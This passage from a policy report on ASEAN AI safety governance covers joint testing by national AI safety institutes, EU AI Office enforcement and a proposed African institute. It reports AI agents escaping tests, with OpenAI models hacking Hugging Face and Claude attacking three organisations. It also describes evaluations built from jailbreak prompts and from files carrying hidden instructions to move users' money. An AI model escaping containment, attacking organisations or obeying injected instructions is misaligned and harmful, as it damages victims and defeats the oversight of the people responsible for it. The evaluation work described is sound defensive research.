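However, hosting a regional body can itself bring in staff and money, and Malaysia's experience gives this some support. MyDIGITAL Corporation's *Budget 2025 Accelerates Malaysia's Transformation in AI* (2024) welcomed a budget that gave the agency responsibility for setting up NAIO and leading the proposal for the ASEAN network. The agency's chief executive, Adrian Marcellus, referred to an allocation for the network. The regional project therefore had some public money before NAIO opened, although the amount is unclear and it probably went towards preparing the proposal, not running a secretariat.

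But that money came from Malaysian taxpayers. The digital ministry also expects foreign governments, companies and universities to help with training and research, according to The Sun's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*, but no contributions have been made public. Among other ASEAN bodies, the disaster relief centre in Jakarta has had years of outside support, while the haze centre, which Indonesia also hosts, still isn't working. Outside partners seem more likely to fund a body that already does something useful.

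Both arguments are partly right because running a secretariat and running tests require different skills. Malaysia could organise meetings, keep a list of experts and store shared test questions before MY-AISafe has evaluated anything. It would find it much harder to judge whether another country's test was any good, but it could ask Singapore's institute to lead the technical work in the meantime. ISIS Malaysia thought a regional network might be more practical than separate institutes because members' resources are so unequal. Its demand for domestic expertise therefore makes most sense as advice to Malaysia, not as a condition for every member.

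These five states didn't wait to build national capacity before joining the network. Malaysia began planning its national office and the regional network at about the same time, and announced its safety institute nine months after the leaders' declaration. Vietnam endorsed the network before it passed its AI law. Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines endorsed it without a dedicated AI law. Singapore, which had a safety institute in 2024, comes closest to building capacity first, but it didn't need the institute to join. The Declaration required nothing of its members, so even states with no AI testers could sign.

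The order will matter more once the network has work to divide among its members. The Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* argues that members need national AI offices, with technical support and funding, for ASEAN's voluntary principles to have any effect domestically. Each country could begin with one named official who can receive a warning and pass it to the right regulator. That would be enough for the network to start work, and two or three members with the staff for it could then run a joint test.

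The table shows Malaysia's position in late 2026. For the other countries, it shows the latest position described above, which dates from the end of 2025 for Indonesia and the Philippines.

| | Body in charge | Law | Budget and technical staff | Ability to test a model | Who receives an incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | AI Malaysia, under the digital ministry | Voluntary guidelines; bill due in early 2027 | Nearly RM15 million for 2027; staff numbers unclear | Planned, through MY-AISafe | A Central AI Authority, if the bill passes |
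| Vietnam | Ministry of Science and Technology | AI law in force since March 2026 | Development fund; staff numbers unclear | Law requires assessments; state's own ability unclear | State authorities, through a national portal |
| Thailand | ETDA | Draft law | Unclear | Advisory centre; testing ability unclear | Unclear until the law is final |
| Indonesia | Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs | Ethics circular; two draft presidential regulations | Unclear | Unclear | No dedicated AI channel known |
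| Philippines | Several departments | Competing bills | Unclear | Research centre; testing ability unclear | Privacy commission, for data breaches only |

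## Joint testing among national AI safety institutes

Most ASEAN governments would struggle to test an AI model alone. The International Network of national AI safety institutes is the best evidence so far that countries can share the work, because its members have tested the same models together, compared scores and published their methods. They have mostly tested models that anyone can download. Testing the newest models before release still depends on a few American companies and, increasingly, on the US government.

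### Ten members and a new name

Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and their institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Singapore is the only member from ASEAN.

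In their *Mission statement* (2024), the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes planned to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. They planned to share research and test results only "as appropriate", so a member can withhold a result without breaking its commitment.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the new name to the group's evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with AI. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, pointed out that the new name no longer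 included the word "safety".

American politics probably contributed to the Network's change of name. The US institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it, said the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. The Trump administration may find it easier to support a group that measures AI than one with "safety" in its name. The change made less difference to the joint tests, which had focused on measurement methods from the start.

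### How a joint test works

The second of the Network's three exercises is the easiest to follow because *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes each step. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise and presented the first results in February 2025 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). They wanted to know whether models' safeguards hold in different languages and whether an AI model can reliably mark the answers.

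The participants picked Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Both are open-weight, so an institute could test them without special access. A third model, from a different family, was the automated judge.

The exercise started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The institutes used people and software to produce more than 6,000 translations in nine other languages, and native speakers checked them. Singapore then ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the set-up affected the results.

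Singapore wrote a scoring guide for the people marking the answers. An acceptable answer had to be relevant and could not enable harm. Markers recorded separately whether the model had refused. After discussion, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither category.

Human markers at each institute scored the answers in one to three languages, and the institute compared their scores with the judge model's. When the two disagreed, the human score counted. In one prompt, the user claimed to own a lock of a man's hair, gave his name and address, and asked about running a DNA test on it. The tested model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge model accepted this answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human marker rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

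The best example of testers reconciling their results is the first exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a pilot in late 2024. American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same model on the same school maths problems, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points. According to the Network (2024), they shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's answers and the way the software picked out the final number. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. If Singapore had worked alone, it might have published the lower figure.

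Two institutes can score the same model differently without either making a mistake. In a reading test from the same pilot, the American testers scored the model at 82.7 and the British at 73.3, partly because the Americans had spent more time improving their instructions to it. The two scores measure slightly different things, so institutes need to report how much help they gave the model.

### What the three exercises found

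| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 (history) | First results in February 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Participants | US, UK and Singapore, with input from other members | All members except the US | All members except the US |
| Subject | Maths, reading and multilingual ability | Safeguards in different languages | AI agents: fraud, data leaks and cyberattacks |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for fraud and leaks, two for cyberattacks, all unnamed |
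| Languages | 14 in one of three tests | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |

The pilot was useful mainly as practice. Participants knew that some of the tests were already too easy to distinguish between good models. The model did better in English than in any other language, and much better than in Swahili or Yoruba.

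In the second exercise, safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, and every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. This gap is much smaller than the one between English and Khmer in the invented bank fraud example, but the exercise didn't include Khmer. Some results were also well below the averages. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in at least one other language.

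The Malay results are the most relevant to ASEAN. The models sometimes mixed Malay with similar languages, and sometimes gave a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions. The third exercise dropped Malay, and neither the second nor the third included Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Khmer or Lao.

The automated judge disagreed with human markers on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. It often missed harm in answers that opened with a warning. These errors are a strong argument for including countries with few engineers but many native speakers in joint testing. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the institutes ran the test only once in each language and most languages had few markers.

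The third exercise covered AI agents and the tools they use. In one type of test, an agent received a harmless request to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else. The agents passed far fewer tests than the chatbots had. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other.

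Not all of these low scores represent dangerous behaviour, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tests, by using its tools badly. The tools were simulated, and some agents detected this. The automated judges did worse than before, disagreeing with people on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and language.

Britain led a separate set of cyberattack tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office. Doubling the computing allowance made almost no difference to the models' success, though that result may not apply to stronger models. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the British institute was warning that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do. A small institute could therefore follow the agreed method and still conclude that a dangerous model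 is fairly safe.

The United States, which helped lead the pilot, is not listed as a participant in the later exercises, although the cyber testers used software from its centre. There appears to be no public report of a fourth exercise.

### The guidance promised for July 2026

The Network has recently focused more on writing down good practice. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points members agreed on, such as stating an evaluation's purpose in advance, making the evaluation repeatable and considering different languages. In April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised that fuller guidance would come at the institutes' next meeting in July.

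Members met in Seoul, and the guidance came out on time. The AI Security Institute announced it on 23 July in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Australian government published it the next day in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) and said that its own institute had contributed.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who did not build the model, and covers existing tests that software can mark. It recommends that they define exactly what they want to measure, check that the test measures it, and find out whether the model might have seen the questions during training. It also recommends comparing the automated marks with human ones on a representative sample.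 The disagreements over Japanese and Telugu show that this comparison is necessary.

The guidance does not cover red-teaming, AI agents, human uplift studies or automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Cambodia's digital ministry, for example, could use the general advice but would not find a method for checking whether a chatbot refuses to write fake bank messages in Khmer. The members plan to work on agents next.

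The Network still does better than ASEAN AI Safe on the five-part test for operational practice. It has a coordinator and written procedures, and has completed three exercises. The staff and money mostly belong to its members, so the amount of testing depends on what each member is willing to contribute.

### How six countries equipped themselves

Taking part in joint testing doesn't require a large team. Vij and colleagues credit 46 people from nine participants, about five each, and some may have worked on it for only a few days. Public data on the institutes' staff numbers are scarce, and their budgets are almost as hard to compare.

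Canada has budgeted CA$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, according to *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The institute opened in November 2024 inside the federal industry department and works with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research organisation. In the second exercise, the Canadian team handled Cantonese. They translated prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts no longer made sense as tests of misuse.

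Part of the second exercise came from AnswerCarefully, a set of safety questions developed at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. Japan also had the equipment to run the Japanese tests on its own.

South Korea's institute ran extra experiments in the third exercise. It tested one model at 11 settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, and found no significant effect on safety. It also compared larger and smaller models and found that the larger ones were generally safer, with one exception it couldn't fully explain.

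Australia initially drew on researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, for the second exercise, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). By July 2026 it was contributing through its own AI safety institute. Malaysia could similarly draw on its universities while MY-AISafe recruits.

Kenya may be the best precedent for ASEAN's poorer members. It wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools the agents needed. It also helped analyse the cyberattack results. Singapore ran the main fraud tests, so Kenya could contribute its knowledge without running everything itself.

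India has an institute but isn't a member of the Network and did not take part in the three exercises. The third exercise tested Hindi and Telugu with speakers from the participating institutes. India has the relevant languages and technical skills but is outside the group that decides how to test those languages.

### What institutes can share

The joint exercises involved public tests and, for the most part, models that were easy to obtain. Other information is much more sensitive. Thurnherr proposes that the British and American institutes ask two questions before sharing anything with the Network: whether it includes company secrets or sensitive research, and whether a leak could increase dangerous capabilities or threaten national security. The answers produce three groups:

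- **Share by default:** standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute.
- **Decide case by case:** early research, forecasts of what models will be able to do, detailed test methods, and results once a model is on sale.
- **Withhold from the Network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally:** results from unreleased models, access to those models, companies' technical secrets, and detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

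This cautious scheme would leave most members without the information they need for an early warning. If Britain found before a model's release that it was unusually good at bank fraud, Singapore might hear about it only if the two governments had a separate understanding. Thurnherr also sees a danger in sharing too much, because institutes that all adopt the same method may all miss the same problem.

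*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, including Thurnherr, examines the harder case of cooperation between rivals such as the United States and China. They worry that joint work could make AI more dangerous in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or let someone hide a back door in shared software. They consider shared protocols and ways to verify what others are doing with AI particularly suitable for cooperation. They are more wary of testing AI for chemical or biological weapons risks, which can reveal sensitive information.

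The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. Both sides wanted fewer accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. By the same reasoning, a method for testing fraud safeguards in Malay or Khmer seems a good candidate for sharing. ASEAN would find it easier to get help with this than with bioweapons tests, particularly as several members work closely with both Washington and Beijing.

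Institutes also differ in what they tell the public. The Canadian institute argues for being as open as possible about purpose and method while withholding dangerous test material and successful jailbreaks, according to the AI Security Institute. The British government is more guarded about which models it has. When a member of parliament asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release, the minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A foreign ministry asking the same question is unlikely to get a fuller answer.

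### Access to the newest models

Better testing methods don't help an institute that can't access the model. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the company gave the model to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. Most other governments had to rely on what these users chose to tell them.

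The British institute did get access to Mythos, tested it in simulated cyberattacks and published an evaluation the same month. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Kendall said the evaluation had shown that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute. Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners. These countries could learn a good deal from Britain's results but would need access to the model to check them.

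Britain's own access then proved less secure than it looked. In June the US government blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched off both models everywhere. Britain asked for an exemption and was refused, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. CEPA reports that the ban lasted several weeks.

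Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, although similar American bodies had received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was reportedly the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not explain the decision. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their models until US authorities judged them secure.

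Washington reversed that policy in October after British lobbying. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that the institute could test the next models but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The report also calls the institute the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates powerful models. If Britain can lose access within a few months, a new institute in Kuala Lumpur should not plan its work around getting access.

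Institutes without early access to closed models can test open-weight models instead. The AI Security Institute found that recent ones were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that tests only open models would discover a new ability months after it appeared in the leading companies' models, and criminals could download the model the same day the institute did. Early access matters much less for everyday fraud, which a ministry can test for once a chatbot is on sale.

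## The EU AI Office and the proposed African institute

Britain's institute gets access to new models only if companies and, lately, the US government agree, while the European Union's AI Office can demand access by law. Researchers proposed an African institute in 2025, but it has yet to open. ASEAN AI Safe is between the EU office and the African institute, since it has the approval of ASEAN's leaders and a host city but no powers.

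### What EU law requires

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the 2024 AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. According to the European Commission, providers of models that pose "systemic risks" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce those risks, run evaluations, report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattacks. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) gives the usual threshold for systemic risk as 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training, a tenth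 of the figure that Schwab and colleagues use to define a frontier developer.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. The European Commission says most of the companies with the most advanced models have signed it. Meta refused, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Under the Act's *Article 55*, published by activeMind.legal, a provider of a systemic-risk model must show the Commission another adequate way of complying if it follows neither the Code nor a European standard. ASEAN, by contrast, has no regional law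 that applies to companies that ignore its AI Guide.

### From a complaint to a fine

Suppose the chatbot in the bank fraud example also writes fake bank messages in Maltese. A Maltese company that built its own service on the model could report the developer through a dedicated channel. The AI Office would probably begin with informal talks, which it prefers, and then formally request documents.

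If the documents were insufficient, the Office could test the model itself or have independent experts do it. *Article 92*, on the European Commission's website, lets the Commission request access to the model, including its source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then request safety measures, or ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding.

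Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that refuses access or ignores these requests up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The fake messages might not be enough for the Commission to require safety measures. To do so after an evaluation, it needs "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Its examples of such risks in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A few hundred fraudulent messages in Maltese would be unlikely to qualify, so these powers suit large-scale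 dangers better than everyday fraud.

### What the amendments delayed

The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The main delay is to the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. These rules had been due to start in August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

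The amendments did not delay the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says they expanded its enforcement role. From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the second went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that about ten companies had received the safety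 questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluators should test the models.

AI agents that escaped from tests are a more difficult case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for details in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It does not appear to have fined any company or restricted any model under these rules.

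*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during testing. Four members of the European Parliament argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. If the four members are right, the EU's powers start too late to address some of the most dangerous behaviour.

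The Office may also be short of staff. Before August, Virkkunen told parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The EU announced 38 more in July, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), but The New Indian Express put the total at around 125 in October. These counts may cover different groups of staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

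The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but it still needs access to models to test in them. It took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders, and an EU official admitted to The New Indian Express that this could happen again. The Commission can now fine a company for withholding a model, but it has no such power over the US government if Washington orders the company to withhold it. It could try to block the company's models from the European market, but European users would then lose access to them.

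Under the five-part test for operational practice, the AI Office has a responsible body, staff, public money and written procedures. It also has a record of use, but that record is short and consists mainly of questions.

### Do EU rules protect people elsewhere?

Southeast Asian users could benefit from the AI Act if companies applied its safety rules worldwide. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing arguments about whether companies will do so.

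Christoph, writing in 2026, doubts that the EU's AI Act will spread as its data protection law did. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with that law, and then had no economic reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary the documents that come with it. European customers might get full risk assessments while Cambodian customers get the legal minimum. Keeping two sets of documents is cheap because the company has already paid for the expensive part, building the model.

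Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so the Code becomes a global baseline for companies that sign it.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model, and EU rules could influence those changes if they are specific early enough. The benefit outside Europe would then depend largely on where a company puts its safeguards. Training the model to refuse requests for help with fraud would also protect people in Phnom Penh, who get the same model, while a filter only for European users would not. Training may not be enough, since joint tests by safety institutes found that safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in languages other than English.

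Iradukunda's argument therefore seems stronger for severe risks from the largest models, and Christoph's for most other AI. In both cases the documentation goes to the Commission, and confidentiality rules limit what it can pass on, so a Cambodian regulator might benefit from a safer model without learning what was wrong with the old one.

Both arguments also depend on the EU enforcing its rules. Leicht considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and points to the Act's repeated delays. The delays are weak evidence of this, because the powers over general-purpose models took effect on time. The political worry is more serious, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

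EU rules also spread when other countries copy them. Kenya's 2026 AI bill has risk categories modelled on the EU's, according to iAfrica's *Lawyers Hub and AFD Report Urges Africa-Europe Reset on AI Governance* (2026). The article describes a report by Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, and AFD, France's development agency. They object that Africans had no part in writing the AI Act, even though complying with it can cost the provider of a high-risk system more than €400,000.

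### The plan for an African institute

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) propose an AI safety institute for the whole continent in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They argue that African views have had little influence on international safety work and that the continent faces some risks of its own. During Ethiopia's Tigray war, deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict. In Ghana, criminals use deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives in mobile money scams, similar to the invented bank fraud.

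They also found little existing capacity. An international index recorded evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries, though its data ends in November 2023. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard for local researchers to run large evaluations.

The institute would test AI models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and propose policies to manage them. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, help local regulators and represent African priorities abroad. Alongside it, Segun and colleagues propose:

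- an approach to AI policy based on human rights;
- public education about AI;
- an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages;
- an annual African Union forum, with a mandate of at least ten years, that would also negotiate jointly with technology companies.

The plan calls for a "well-resourced" institute with funding from companies and non-profits, but does not specify a budget or host country. It also leaves open whether the institute would be part of the African Union or independent of it.

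A later paper, *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026), suggests a cheaper way to start. Orembo thinks international testing concentrates on what models can do and neglects the harm that follows when hospitals, banks or governments use them badly. A medical translation model could pass every frontier test and still fail in a language nobody tested. Checking it in Oromo would take native speakers and clinicians, but far less computing power than evaluating a frontier model.

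### What has happened since in Africa

No continental institute appears to have opened by early December 2026. The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 called for an annual conference on AI safety and security. The strategy's first phase ends in 2026 and a review is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?*. In September 2026 the African Union Commission brought ambassadors together in Geneva to coordinate Africa's position in AI negotiations, as iAfrica's *Africa’s AI Push Needs Authority Limits for Autonomous Agents* reports.

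Smart Africa, an alliance whose board includes 42 heads of state, set up an Africa AI Council in November 2025. The council has 15 members, seven ministers and eight independents, including executives from Google and Microsoft, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Its role is to make recommendations, so it cannot replace a testing body.

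The closest thing to the proposed institute is a small centre in Eswatini, which the country's standards authority and the company AICE Africa launched on 27 October 2026. It will train regulators, auditors and standards officers, according to The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. Its testing laboratory is still a proposal.

Progress in individual countries is mixed. Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner, but none of the bodies in Zimbabwe's new AI strategy is operating yet. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after readers found that AI had made up some of its references.

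Funders have shown more interest in spreading AI than in testing it. In February 2026, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched an initiative to raise up to $10 billion by 2035, mainly for AI adoption, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank, UNDP and Partners Launch the Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). The Nairobi report proposes a separate $200 million fund for AI governance over five years. Even a small part of either could support an institute, but no one has publicly committed any of this money to one.

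### What ASEAN has and lacks

ASEAN could not copy the AI Office just by adopting an AI law. The AI Act applies directly in all 27 EU countries, and companies can challenge a fine in a common court. ASEAN has no equivalent court, and its new digital economy agreement seems to require only cooperation on AI. If ASEAN decided that a chatbot was unsafe, the eleven member governments would each have to take it off their own markets. Members' equal contributions would also hardly pay for an office of more than 100 people.

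However, ASEAN members could ask companies to give ASEAN AI Safe the risk assessments they already prepare for the EU. Companies might remove trade secrets or refuse altogether, but if Christoph is right that documentation is cheap once the model exists, they could not easily object to the cost.

The African plan is a more realistic model for ASEAN than the EU AI Office because an institute that tests and advises needs neither a court nor a common market law. It does need a host and steady funding. ASEAN has a host in Malaysia, but neither it nor the African institute has a confirmed budget.

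Segun and colleagues are clearer about what their proposed African institute would do than ASEAN's leaders are about ASEAN AI Safe. The institute would test models, and the early warning system they propose would have to cover a minimum number of languages. ASEAN AI Safe could set a similar target, starting with Khmer and Lao.

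## What Japan, South Korea, China and the United States offer Southeast Asia

While ASEAN AI Safe waits for a budget, larger countries are making their own AI offers to its members. The United States did so on 15 November 2026, China and South Korea on the 16th, and Japan on the 17th. Some of these offers could bring the network money and expertise, but others could give its members less reason to use it. Most are about adopting AI or securing supplies of chips and minerals, and only Japan's offer covers model testing in any detail.

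### Japan

Japan made its first offer on 26 October 2025, the day ASEAN's leaders declared the safety network. The *ASEAN-Japan Co-Creation Initiative for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025) has four pillars: developing AI solutions together, helping with laws and strategies, training people, and supporting infrastructure, including AI models for local languages. AI security appears only as one item under the training pillar.

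The digital ministers of ASEAN and Japan went further in Hanoi on 15 January 2026. They agreed in the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026) to work on AI testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods, including through an "ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing". This work goes through ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance, while the safety network has a separate Partnership Programme that focuses on capacity building. If the ministers keep to this division, the Working Group would develop tests and the network would train people to run them. That would reduce the overlap between the two bodies but leave the more technical work with the Working Group, which is the older of the two. The ministers gave no funding figures or deadlines for either programme.

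They also plan to map the Hiroshima Process code of conduct onto ASEAN's guide on generative AI. Under Japan's chairmanship in 2023, the G7 countries agreed on this voluntary code for companies that develop advanced AI. A company that already follows the code could use the map to see which parts of the ASEAN guide it meets.

Japan also wants to help Southeast Asian countries build their own AI. Its communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, said many of these countries wanted to avoid relying too much on foreign systems, according to The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI development initiative*. Hayashi agreed with Cambodia's telecommunications minister, Chea Vandeth, to cooperate on a Khmer language model. Such a model could itself write fake bank messages in Khmer, so it would need testing too. But the project will need Khmer text and speakers, which would also be useful for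 testing other companies' chatbots.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced the Japan–ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership at the Manila summit on 17 November 2026, presenting it as a response to the risks of AI's rapid development, according to the Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* (2026). The partnership involves exchanging information and good practice, according to a Kyodo report relayed by 72news.ru's *Япония и страны АСЕАН осудили политику экономического принуждения* (2026). Sharing knowledge is also the first function of ASEAN AI Safe. News reports of the summit do not name an office that will run the partnership, give a budget or explain how it relates to the network. Japanese officials could give the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur its first regular work by going through it, but the eleven ministries will need the secretariat less if Japan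 deals with them directly.

Japan has a reasonable record of following through on plans with ASEAN. In CNA's *Japan seeks bigger role in Southeast Asia's security landscape*, its ambassador to ASEAN, Koji Yonetani, said officials had carried out or started more than 90% of the 130 initiatives the two sides listed in 2023. "Started" could mean a single meeting, so Japan's years of support for the AHA Centre, ASEAN's disaster relief body, are better evidence. Japan also has products to sell. At a session it held during ASEAN's AI summit, it promoted Japanese AI companies and proposed wider use of AI in small businesses, according to VOV's *Nhật Bản chủ động thúc đẩy hợp tác AI với ASEAN*.

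### South Korea

South Korean President Lee Jae Myung proposed an ASEAN-ROK AI Companionship Initiative in Manila on 16 November 2026. The initiative aims to broaden access to the benefits of AI, according to SunStar's *Asean, South Korea eye $300B annual trade as FTA talks begin* (2026). Lee said South Korea would take the lead in ensuring that everyone benefits from advances in AI, according to The Korea Times' *Lee pledges to expand AI, cultural cooperation with ASEAN* (2026). Neither report mentions a budget, a start date or any safety work.

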